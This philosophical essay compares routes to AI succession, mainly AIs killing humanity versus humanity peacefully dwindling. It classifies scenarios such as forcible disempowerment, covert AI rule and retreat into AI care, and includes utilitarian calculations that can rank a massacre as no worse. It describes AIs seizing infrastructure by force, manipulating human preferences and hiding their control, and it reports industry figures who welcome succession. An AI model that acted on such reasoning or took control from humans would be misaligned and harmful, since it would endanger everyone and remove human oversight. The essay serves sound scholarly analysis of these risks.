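# Violent takeover and peaceful dwindling as routes to AI succession

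## The question and the terms it needs

AI succession is the replacement of humans by artificial intelligence systems as the holders of power, as the world's inhabitants, or as both. AI systems might kill people, or seize control by force and leave them alive. People might have too few children to replace themselves, or might choose to give up control and live in the care of machines. Philosophers who study human extinction disagree about whether any of these futures could be acceptable, and so do the people who build AI. They disagree partly about the outcome and partly about how it would be reached, including whether the route should still matter once the new world is established.

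In the year 2400, two possible worlds each have no humans and a large population of AI systems with rich and happy lives. The two populations are identical, down to their friendships and half-finished projects, but the worlds have different pasts. In the killing world, the AIs killed every human in 2050. In the dwindling world, nobody killed anyone. People had small families, each generation was smaller than the one before, and the last human died of old age some time in the 2300s. The question is whether one of these worlds is better than the other, and if so, by how much.

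The dwindling world looks better at first glance, but it is hard to say why, since nobody alive in 2400 is better off in it. Perhaps it is better by exactly the years of life that the killing took away. Perhaps the killing reflects badly on the AIs who did it but doesn't make the world itself any worse. Or perhaps no amount of later happiness could make up for the killing.

The two worlds have to be set up somewhat artificially. AIs that had killed eight billion people would presumably remember it, and that memory would make them a different population from AIs without it. We therefore assume that no memories or records survive in either world, and that nobody in 2400 could work out which past was theirs.

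The route is the way the transition happens, from the first loss of human power or numbers to the settled result. The end state is the settled world afterwards, described without its history. The killing world and the dwindling world have the same end state but different routes. A score is a number or rank for how good a whole world is, including its past. Two worlds with the same end state might therefore get different scores, and the main dispute is whether they should. Valuable successors are AI successors with experiences that are good for them and that count morally. The AIs of 2400 are valuable successors by stipulation.

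### Wrong, harmful, worse

People who argue about cases like this often treat three questions as one: whether the act was wrong, whether it was bad for those who lived through it, and whether the resulting world is worse.

Wrongdoing, harm and a worse world don't always occur together. If someone poisons a neighbour's tea and the neighbour pours it away without drinking any, the poisoner did something seriously wrong, but nobody was harmed and the world is hardly worse. An earthquake is terrible for the people it buries, but nobody did wrong. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, on most views they do nothing wrong, and they harm nobody because the child never exists. Yet there is one fewer happy life, and some philosophers think that alone makes the world worse.

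Two of the answers are easy for the killing world. The AIs committed the largest murder in history (assuming they are the sort of agents who can do wrong), and some eight billion people lost the rest of their lives. In the dwindling world, it is possible that nobody wronged anybody, and nobody died early, though the last few people may have been lonely. None of this settles how good either world is. Someone can consistently believe that the killing was as wrong as an act can be and that the world it led to is as good as the other one, though this may sound callous. Many moral philosophers accept constraints, which are rules (such as the one against murder) that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better result. Constraints would make no sense if "wrong" meant "makes the world worse".

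People judge countries in a similar way. A massacre four hundred years ago does not lower their estimate of how well a country's citizens live now. It is less obvious whether the massacre should lower their rating of the country's whole history, and the matched pair raises the same question on a larger scale.

The simplest rule for scoring worlds is the total view, which holds that one world is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. It counts well-being equally whoever has it and whenever they have it. The total view gives no weight to murder in itself. The killing world loses the years its victims would have lived, along with the lives of all the later, smaller generations. It may also gain something if AIs could fill the space left by humans three centuries sooner than in the other world. With enough happy AIs in those centuries, the total view would rank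 the killing world higher. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the total view, and others as a reason to distrust their first reaction to the pair.

### Dying out and having died out

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct, the process by which a species disappears, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The difference is much like that between dying and being dead. Someone may dread a painful death but feel nothing at the thought of no longer existing, while someone who dreads both would be only partly comforted by the promise of a painless death.

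Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused human extinction. Both say yes, but the first means only that the pandemic would cause horrific suffering and cut short about eight billion lives. The second agrees, but thinks that by far the worst part is that a vast number of future people would never exist. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that there might be 500 trillion of them if humanity lasts another ten million years. The first person, who cares only about the process of going extinct, replies that nobody can suffer from never having existed. Philosophers call this position the equivalence view. The further-loss view is the position that Being Extinct is a loss over and above the process.

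By 2400 humans are extinct in both worlds of the matched pair, so the worlds differ only in Going Extinct. Succession also affects how bad Being Extinct is. If nothing comes after humans, Sagan's 500 trillion future lives are lost. If valuable successors come after them, much of what Torres's second respondent would mourn the loss of will still exist, in other bodies. The remaining loss is whatever was good about there being humans in particular, and people disagree widely about how much that is.

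The phrase "human extinction" is also ambiguous. Most people take it to mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*. Torres points out that many futurists use "humanity" for *Homo sapiens* together with any successors, including wholly non-biological ones. Some add a condition, such as a moral status comparable to that of humans, which valuable successors might well meet. On that usage, the AIs of the killing world could murder every living person without causing human extinction. Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite things. It is clearer to use "human" only for *Homo sapiens* and "successor" for whatever follows.

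### Losing control and ceasing to exist

Succession covers two losses, and in 2026 a critic of the idea named the views that welcome each. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgments should not steer the future. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe without humans or any other organic life, in which only AIs had experiences, could have moral worth and could even be better than a human future.

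The control version comes in degrees. At the mild end, AIs do some of the work of government because, for example, it might be possible to prove that an AI is incorruptible, which nobody can do for a human official. The critic finds this entirely reasonable. At the far end, humans stop making choices, even about their own lives, and AI systems choose for them based on the AIs' own judgment.

Either loss can happen without the other. Elon Musk expects people to be "like pet Labradors" after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), Madison Mills reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). A pet Labrador may live very comfortably but decides almost nothing. Conversely, humanity could dwindle to extinction without losing control, if its last ten thousand members owned everything on Earth and every AI obeyed them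 until the last of them died.

Torres (2026) doubts that the two losses would stay separate for long. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* considers the hope that ordinary humans will live on beside digital "posthumans" who run the world, and finds it implausible because humans would be useless to the rulers and would keep using resources the rulers wanted for other things. This prediction depends on the rulers not caring about humans for their own sake. If it is right, a loss of control that looks harmless may be an early stage of a route that ends with no humans at all.

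### Who argues for succession

Few people openly welcome succession, but some of them work close to the technology. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to build a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence American AI policy. A researcher at one of the big AI companies told the reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had already accused Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a future that belonged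 to digital minds, and in 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon started effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible even at humanity's expense. Musk has since moved some way towards Page. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system, and many readers took Musk to be saying that humans should do the same.

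Torres objects to the label "AI successionist" because it leaves out a larger group of people who also expect posthumans to supplant the biological species but want to become those posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The successors in the matched pair are AIs built from scratch, so the question of whether a person could survive as software does not arise.

Advocates of succession have said more about the successors than about the transition. Torres criticizes those who want humans to hand over power willingly for not thinking through how a human-run world would become an AI-run one when nearly all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth do not want that. Faggella at least treats the manner of succession as an open question. His conversation with the writer Robert Wright in NonZero Newsletter (2026) includes a discussion of succession scenarios to avoid.

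The route to succession became a public dispute in November 2026, prompted by a proposal gentler than extinction. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reported that most of the people she met in San Francisco wanted humanity to survive, but that an alarming number of them thought it would be good for humans to entrust the direction of their future to a benevolent AI. She calls this handoverism and reserves "successionism" for the wish that humans disappear. Succession in the broad sense includes both. In *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Michael Parekh (2026) says the idea differs from a science-fiction takeover only in its route, with control passing to AI "gently, and by choice". Teslo replies that she cannot see where the consent of most of humanity comes in.

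Two weeks after her essay, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson answered that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control. Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. These values concern how power changes hands, so an AI government that came in by force could violate them even if it ran the hospitals as well as one that people voted for.

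The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is less sure that the companies' position differs much from what they disown. He asks how much their plans amount to their own AIs taking over the world for good reasons. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

### Why the successors' lives have to be good

Whether any AI system has experiences is an open question, and the matched pair assumes that the successors do and that their lives go well. The two worlds could be alike in 2400 without this assumption, since two Earths full of unconscious machines would also differ only in their pasts. But on most views both of those worlds would be disasters, and the only question left would be which was worse. If the successors' lives are good, the dwindling world becomes a serious candidate for a good outcome, and it makes sense to ask whether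 the killing in the takeover spoils an end state that would otherwise be worth having.

The assumption is also the main premise of those who advocate succession. At the New York symposium, Faggella described consciousness as a flame that humans carry for now and that AI might carry much further. Critics often answer that the machines may feel nothing, and they may be right. But that objection applies equally to even the most peaceful handover, so it doesn't show whether the manner of succession matters.

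The assumption also hides an argument against killing. Outside a thought experiment, nobody can see 2400 in advance, and if AIs had just killed eight billion people, an onlooker would have strong reason to doubt that anything good would follow. The matched pair deliberately excludes this argument, which treats the killing as evidence about what comes next and would lose its force if the onlooker already knew how things turned out.

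## Four ways humans could be replaced

Most of the futures that people fear or hope for fall somewhere between AIs killing off humanity and humanity peacefully dwindling. In many of them, humans survive but no longer run anything. Four routes account for most of these possibilities.

The first route is killing, in which the successors' actions cause living humans to die early, by any method and whether or not the successors intend it. The second is forcible disempowerment, in which AIs take control against people's wishes but leave them alive. The third is dwindling, in which people have too few children to replace each generation and nobody dies early. The fourth is retreat into AI care, in which people choose to give up control and live as dependants of AI systems, perhaps in great comfort.

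Five yes-or-no questions tell these routes apart. In the table, "either" marks a question that the definition of the route leaves open.

| Route | Do people die early? | Do the successors use force or threats? | Do births fall below replacement? | Do humans lose control? | Did those affected agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Yes | Either | Either | Yes | No |
| Forcible disempowerment | No | Yes | Either | Yes | No |
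| Dwindling | No | Either | Yes | Either | Either |
| Retreat into AI care | No | No | Either | Yes | Yes |

Knowing only that humanity dwindled tells us very little, because dwindling could have very different causes. Couples could prefer small families, or an AI police force could enforce a one-child law.

Two of the questions rely on terms that need defining. Force means physically compelling people, or threatening them with harm, so that they do something or give something up. Agreement means that the people whose lives, children or power are at stake accept the change and roughly understand it. Eight billion people will never be unanimous, so the answer may be "yes" even though a large minority refused. It may also be "yes" when what people chose differs from what happened. For example, every couple in a dwindling world could be content with one child without ever being asked whether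 they wanted humanity to end.

### What humans lose when they lose control

The question about control is the hardest to answer with a yes or no. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) separates three things people might mean by it. He focuses on takeovers, in which AI systems actively seize power.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone, where power is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Some power over people is harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, but does it with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, making friends and finding something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is humanity's collective loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

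People could suffer one of these without the others. A rich AI might direct human labour by paying wages, which would give it power over its employees without ruining their lives. AIs that took most of the land and raw materials could leave people unable to feed themselves without giving anyone orders. Bales also imagines humanity keeping most of Earth and running it well while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Daily life on Earth could go on much as before, but humans would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

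A "yes" in the control column of the table means that humans are disenfranchised. Domination and incapacitation vary too much within each route to define the column. Someone who has retreated into AI care may have a pleasant life and a legitimate carer, but still no influence on where civilisation is going. Killing people almost always ends their influence, so it also gets a "yes". Bales allows an exception, since humans might leave a plan that AIs carried out after the humans were gone. The last people in a dwindling world could do the same, which is one reason the dwindling row is marked "either".

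Humans could lose control without AIs gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that AI could take this ability away merely by being disruptive enough. If AI systems accidentally wrecked the food supply, humans would lose control of something vital and nobody would gain it. That would be a catastrophe, but it would not be a succession until something else was running the world. Chin and colleagues also stress that control depends on who has it and at what level. For example, a family can decide what to cook tonight without having any influence on whether farming continues.

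One well-known account of losing control fits none of the four routes. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complex and so dependent on them that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Machines do not seize power or use force, nobody dies early, and people never agree to the result. This drift lies between forcible disempowerment and retreat into AI care, and it is closer to retreat the better people understand where they are heading.

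### Cases that are neither violent nor peaceful

Three yes-or-no questions help distinguish kinds of AI succession: whether humans die early, whether the successors use force and whether anyone agreed to it. These questions have eight possible sets of answers, and the words "violent" and "peaceful" describe only two of them. People usually use "violent" to mean yes to the first two questions and no to the third, and "peaceful" to mean the reverse.

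Suppose AIs release a gas that kills every human painlessly and without warning, in their sleep on the same night. Whether this involves force depends on how broadly one uses the word. The AIs compel nobody and nobody is awake to resist, but they do something to eight billion bodies without permission. Either way, the route is killing, because everyone alive loses the years they had left, even though there is no fighting or fear.

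A virus could secretly sterilise everyone without making anyone ill or shortening anyone's life. This is a case of dwindling, because births fall to zero and nobody dies early. It is an unusual case, because people who talk about falling birthrates have voluntary choices in mind, and the virus leaves people no choice. Some will think it almost as bad as the gas, and others will think it much less bad.

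Kaczynski's passage contains a cruder version of the same idea. He supposes that a small human elite controls the machines and no longer needs everyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest. A "humane" one might use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A soft-hearted one might look after them like domestic animals, giving them hobbies and treating anyone who was dissatisfied. These outcomes are close to killing, dwindling and AI care, with the human elite in place of the AI successors. The masses have no choice in any of them, including the last, where they may be happy.

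In a bloodless coup, AIs seize the power grids, banks and armed forces over a single weekend and threaten anyone who interferes. Nobody is hurt, and the AIs govern well for the next century, leaving people healthier and richer than before. This is clearly forcible disempowerment, although it would count as peaceful if judged only by the number of deaths.

It is less clear that the people are dominated. On one view that Bales discusses, power over someone is domination unless the holder uses it for that person's benefit. By this standard, the basketball coach doesn't dominate the team, and a truly benevolent AI government might not dominate people, although the team consents to the coach's power and the people don't consent to the AIs'. On another view, having the ability to control people illegitimately is already domination, so a kind ruler whom nobody can remove dominates them even if it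 never abuses its position. Bales thinks that benefits which are only a by-product don't remove the domination. AIs that kept people comfortable only to prevent rebellion would still dominate them, and the comfort would be a separate benefit to weigh against that harm.

The farmland case is the hardest to classify. AI companies lawfully buy up farmland, at prices that delight the sellers, and cover it with solar panels. Food becomes scarce and expensive, and people with nothing to sell starve. The roboticist Hans Moravec described much the same mechanism in his book *Robot*, in a passage that Joy quotes. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He compared humans to the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which disappeared within a few thousand years after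 a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He also thought that governments could hold this off, perhaps for a long time, by taxing what the robots produced.

In the farmland case, the buyers use no force and the sellers agree to the sale, but the people who starve never agreed to it. This is also killing, which here means only that the successors' actions cause living people to die early. Anyone who thinks a fair purchase can't wrong a third party will dislike the label, though it leaves open whether the buyers did wrong.

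Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a longer version of the story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Robots win legal rights, come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters, and abandon agriculture because it pays less than solar panels. Within a few years most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy. Some people protest violently and the machines kill them "as pests", but most people do not die this way.

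Omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman classify the ways it might happen by who intended to kill. That could be a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, the AI itself, or nobody, as in the farmland story. Someone who means to kill only some people, and in doing so causes the deaths of nearly everyone, counts as having intended omnicide, a rule Critch and Tsimerman take from the law of homicide.

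The five questions concern what happens to humans, so they leave out intent, which is a fact about whoever replaces them. Intent is still worth adding, because the gas and the farmland purchases can get identical answers to all five questions, yet most people would say the AIs that released the gas did something worse. The omnicide taxonomy also has gaps. Critch and Tsimerman set aside infertility and falling birthrates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case this was a mistake. Their scheme therefore has no place for an AI that used the sterilising virus to end humanity. They also don't classify futures by what comes after humans. In their story of a war between states, for example, a dying nation's drones go on fighting, which hardly makes them anyone's successors.

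### Where earlier writers drew the line

The oldest of the current distinctions comes from an argument unrelated to AI. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if humans died out by no longer having children. Because many people mistake this for an argument for killing everyone, Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction", in which something kills the members of a species until none are left, from "dying-extinction", in which the members die in their own time and nobody replaces them.

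He gives two reasons why the difference matters. First, killing cuts lives short, and on the common view that death is bad for the person who dies, an earlier death is worse than a later one. Second, a moral agent who kills someone without proper justification does wrong, whereas a natural death at the end of a full life may be sad without anyone having done wrong.

Benatar's definitions of killing-extinction and dying-extinction don't mention consent, so the distinction is not between forced and voluntary extinction. An asteroid can cause a killing-extinction, and the sterilising virus would cause a dying-extinction, which he also calls "non-generative extinction". His distinction covers two of the five questions, the ones about early death and births. It doesn't cover power, because in his cases nobody is left to hold any. He admits that the two kinds overlap and suggests that readers may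 prefer to think of them as two features of extinction, which is how the table treats them.

Writers on AI have tended to sort the possibilities by what life is like afterwards. The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarized in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In "Conquerors", AI takes control, decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and kills them by a method they don't understand. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them "a graceful exit", which suggests dwindling, and humans come to see the AIs much as proud parents see a child smarter than themselves. In "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

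The Descendants scenario depends heavily on the humans feeling proud, and Conn describes the AIs as making them feel that way. The pride may amount to agreement if it is the humans' own considered judgement, but if the AIs produced it, they may be no freer than the people in the zoo. Bales notes that changing what people believe and want to suit yourself is itself a way of exercising power over them.

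The Zookeeper scenario shows how loosely people use the word "peaceful". Innovation Vista's summary of Tegmark's chapter classes Zookeeper as peaceful coexistence with a friendly AI, and groups Conquerors with Descendants as extinction with replacement. The five questions give nearly the opposite grouping. The humans in the zoo have lost control and hate it, so Zookeeper is at best forcible disempowerment. The AI keeps only *some* humans, so something has also happened to the others, and they may have been killed. Conquerors and Descendants both end without humans, but they differ in whether people die early, which is the main difference between the two worlds of 2400.

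Two more of Tegmark's scenarios differ in whether people know what has happened. Under "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society by strict rules, and most people think this is good. Under "Protector God", an AI looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it preserves their feeling of being in charge. People under the dictator could have chosen to retreat into AI care, but people under the Protector God can't have agreed to an arrangement they don't know about, although they may well be happier. Their case belongs with the drift that Kaczynski described, except that it was deliberate.

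Moravec had been writing about humanity's graceful exit since the 1980s. His book *Mind Children* (1988) predicts a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (excerpted on organism.earth). The phrase describes an illegitimate seizure of power by one's own children. Moravec meant that culture, which now depends on human bodies and brains, would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves.

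In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) calls the machines a possible "worthy successor", the phrase Faggella uses now. In that essay, industry moves into space while humans stay on Earth, which becomes a nature preserve that the machines pay for. Bales's divided galaxy, described three decades later, is nearly the same arrangement.

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes how humans would live. Once robots run the essential industries, the owners of robot companies keep collecting profits, and most other people make a living by selling services to these owners. The majority then vote to tax the companies and pay themselves a pension, and they lower the retirement age until the pension covers people from birth. Moravec calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Robots never get the vote, and their makers build the law into them so that they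 have no wish to cheat. Humans formally remain in charge, but the companies must compete for human customers, so they learn to understand human minds far better than humans do and end up steering people "like adults redirecting toddlers".

Whether the retirement counts as AI care therefore depends on whether "control" means having the vote or getting one's way. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), which summarises the later book, describes humans who own the companies only nominally and live perhaps like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets, a comparison Musk later made with Labradors.

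Moravec refused to call any of this a demise. In a 1995 interview, part of which Elon University has preserved, he said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. The comparison fits dwindling, since parents normally live out their lives and their children do not cause their deaths, but it does not fit the free market he also described, in which robots price humans out of food. The idea of a last biological generation still circulates, though often with uploaded minds in place of robot heirs. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley host who congratulated his dinner guests on being the last humans who would need to think about procreating biologically.

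### How one route turns into another

A route ends only when the result is settled. If people vote to hand over power and the AIs kill them forty years later, the whole sequence counts as one route, killing, even though the voters agreed only to the handover. During those forty years, everyone would have classified the events as retreat into AI care, reasonably, given the evidence they had.

In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, an AI built to entertain people on social media obtains a copy of a far more capable system. The two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Only a minority of humans accept them as a government, and a world war kills a large part of humanity before the AIs' side wins. The survivors have pleasant and entertaining lives, and many fall in love with AI companions whose job is to keep them quiet. Meanwhile, the rulers build a robot economy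 that can run without people. Nobody notices, because humans no longer have the power to investigate it. Once the robots can do everything, the rulers begin to harvest living things, including humans, for materials and fuel.

The story is only a scenario and is not evidence that AIs would behave like this. It includes two changes that could end a period of good treatment. The rulers stopped needing humans, and humans lost the means of finding out. The rulers' feelings did not have to change, because they had never cared about humans for their own sake.

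Bales argues that AIs have a motive to control humans if they are strong enough to succeed but weak enough to benefit from human labour or fear human resistance. He calls this range the Goldilocks zone, and he isn't sure it exists, since any AI able to subdue humanity might have no use for it. An AI that became too powerful for this zone would no longer have a reason to dominate people. It might then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were modest, and their disempowerment would be temporary. But it would also have one less reason not to harm them. If its goals were unlimited, it might want their land, and even the matter in their bodies, although they posed no threat. Bales thinks the arguments for AIs with such extreme goals are speculative.

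He also describes a more general link between losing power and dying out. At present, people who want humanity to continue make many of the decisions that affect its survival. Disenfranchisement removes that protection if the new decision-makers don't share that wish. The argument holds whether humans lost their influence in a war or gave it away at an election. How much protection is lost depends on what the AIs care about, which is why Bales's paper relies so heavily on the assumption that they lack concern for humans.

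AIs that were never party to the arrangement might also threaten humans. Moravec expected robot companies to send research divisions into space. In another interview excerpt preserved by Elon University, he said that if the parent company failed, its division would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The retired humans would then face machines that took local materials to make more machines. His 1993 essay partly addresses this with rules that oblige law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws and might extend to defending the planet. The humans' safety would then depend on their own robots winning.

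One route can also turn into another without anyone seizing control. Benatar points out that a species often disappears because killing leaves too few members to replace themselves, and the remnant then dies out. The reverse also happens, when a species that has failed to breed loses its last few members to killing. Dwindling can also lead to humans being cared for by AI. Benatar expects the last human generation to have a hard time, with no younger people to grow food, keep order or run the hospitals, and some might die early as a result. In an AI succession, machines could do that work. The last humans would then depend on AI systems for everything, even those who had wanted only small families and had never wanted to give up control.

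## How heavily the transition weighs against the future after it

The transition from a human world to an AI one might take days or centuries, while the world that follows could last for millions of years. Judging the outcome as a whole requires deciding how much a short, terrible transition can count against a long, happy future. That depends partly on whether the disappearance of humans is a loss in itself.

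### A massacre and a voluntary fading-out

On the equivalence view, human extinction can be bad only because of how it happens, not because there are no people afterward. A massacre of eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe, but only because no other could have so many victims. If everyone freely chose to have no children and lived contentedly to the end, nothing bad would have happened, even if an AI had used honest arguments to convince them that having children is wrong.

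In practice, a peaceful dwindling would probably cause some harm. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people who expected humanity to end soon would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value. On the equivalence view, this loss is a harm. So is the loss of the years that a painless massacre takes from its victims, provided that death harms the person who dies, as most people believe.

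Henry Sidgwick (1907) gave an early version of the further-loss view in *The Methods of Ethics*. He called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, even though nobody would have to die early. He didn't conclude that any individual does wrong by staying celibate, because he saw no danger of too few births. That defense of celibacy is much weaker once a population has started to die out.

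Sidgwick's judgment that it would be a crime for everyone to refuse to have children depends on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. If that belief is true, nothing left in a childless world could be as happy as the people who would have lived. But valuable successors might be just as happy, or happier, and then his reason for calling the refusal a crime would no longer apply.

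Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. On the equivalence view, with today's population, the larger war would be worse only by about 80 million deaths, added to nearly eight billion.

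The two views agree that a massacre is worse than a voluntary fading-out by the suffering it causes and the years of life it cuts off. They disagree about how bad the fading-out is. If it is not bad at all, everything bad about a violent takeover comes from the massacre, but if it already means losing humanity's whole future, the massacre makes a terrible outcome slightly worse.

### Counting life-years

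The total view, one kind of further-loss view, lets us roughly calculate how much "slightly" amounts to. Suppose AIs kill eight billion people who would each have had 40 more good years. This destroys 320 billion life-years (3.2 × 10¹¹).

The estimate of 500 trillion future people comes from an article on nuclear war by Sagan (1983), who assumed a steady population and lives of about 100 years. Together, those people would live 5 × 10¹⁶ years. The life-years lost in the killing come to about one part in 156,000 of that total.

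Sagan used his estimate to argue that extinction was about a million times worse than a war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that extinction is bad because it makes living people suffer and prevents the well-being that future people would have had, but that large enough benefits to the present generation could outweigh both harms. On Sagan's figures, each of the eight billion people alive would need extra well-being worth about six million good years to outweigh them.

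Valuable successors could fill the gap much more easily, because they could be as numerous as the people they replaced and could go on for as long. If their lives are as good as human lives would have been, they make up for the 5 × 10¹⁶ life-years. They could also make up for the 320 billion life-years that the victims lost. If the AIs use the victims' land and energy from the day of the massacre, and eight billion new AIs each enjoy the 40 good years that one victim would have had, the total is the same as if nobody had been killed. On the total view, the massacre has then made the world no worse.

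Peaceful dwindling can even lose more well-being than a massacre. Suppose that in 2050 humans agree to have no more children, and the last of them dies 120 years later. Five billion AIs already exist and could live far better with the resources humans are using. Each year they wait, each AI misses out on extra well-being equal to that of a good year of human life. Over 120 years, the five billion AIs lose the equivalent of 600 billion such years (6 × 10¹¹), nearly twice what the massacre would have destroyed.

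This result depends on the AIs gaining nothing until the last human is dead. But people would die throughout the 120 years, leaving land vacant. If the AIs' lives improved as this happened, waiting would lose them only a third as much, or 200 billion life-years, because a human alive in 2050 has 40 years left on average, not 120. The peaceful route would then be better again. If the AIs can live well in orbit or in the desert without taking anything from humans, they don't have to wait at all, and the full 320 billion life-years count against killing.

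| What the AIs gain from human deaths | Cost of killing (billion life-years) | Cost of waiting (billion life-years) | Better route on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 320 | 0 | Dwindling, by 320 |
| Eight billion new AIs take people's places and live equally well | 320 | 320 | Neither |
| Five billion AIs live better once the last human dies | 320 | 600 | Killing, by 280 |
| Five billion AIs live better by degrees, as each human dies | 320 | 200 | Dwindling, by 120 |

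The ranking turns on who would get more well-being out of the same resources and on how soon they could have them.

### The cost of delay

The loss from waiting is small here because the example stays on Earth. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many potential lives a civilisation capable of settling other stars might lose through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second's delay in settling it would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. The loss would be far larger if minds ran on computers. Bostrom assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds,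 and each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives.

Even on the lower figure, delaying settlement by a thousandth of a second prevents more lives than killing everyone now on Earth would end. If killing humans brought settlement forward by any noticeable amount, the world where they were killed would be better on the total view.

It is far from clear that it would. AIs that wanted the stars could leave Earth to its inhabitants, much as Moravec's robots do, and give up one planet out of a vast number. Humans would cause a delay only if they held up the departure, for instance by controlling the launch sites or by insisting on decades of safety tests. (Some would certainly insist.)

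Bostrom also concludes that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays people can affect last only years or decades. He estimates that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, waiting 120 years for the last humans to die would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a good future by about one in eight million.

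Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares about people who exist or will exist but sees no loss when someone never comes into existence. For this person, sudden extinction is bad because it takes about 40 years of life from everyone alive, a harm Bostrom puts in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. New AIs created as a result of the massacre would not make up for it. The five billion AIs in the waiting example are harder to dismiss, because they already exist and are worse off every year that the humans remain. Waiting can therefore still be harmful even without the total view.

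### The World Destruction Argument

Many people will think the third row of the table shows that the theory behind it is false. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, the theory that only minimising suffering matters morally. Killing everyone painlessly would end all human suffering, so a negative utilitarian seems committed to doing it. Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem in Swedish in 1955, against his own theory, and R. N. Smart raised it in English three years later.

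In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson (2019) points out that ordinary utilitarians, who usually make this objection, face a similar one. It uses a case he calls "Suboptimal Earth", which is close to the killing world of 2400.

1. According to traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as great a sum of well-being, with suffering subtracted, as any other available act.
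2. Someone could be in a position to kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, so that the future contained more well-being than it would on any other option, if only slightly.
3. Traditional utilitarianism therefore implies that it would be right to kill and replace everyone.
4. It would be wrong to do so.
5. Traditional utilitarianism is therefore mistaken, or at least less plausible than it seemed.

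Knutsson doesn't try to prove the last line. He argues only that the replacement case is at least as damaging to traditional utilitarianism as the destruction case is to negative utilitarianism, so nobody should choose traditional over negative utilitarianism on these grounds. Dale Jamieson anticipated the comparison in 1984, when he remarked that a utilitarian seems unable to object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people take their place.

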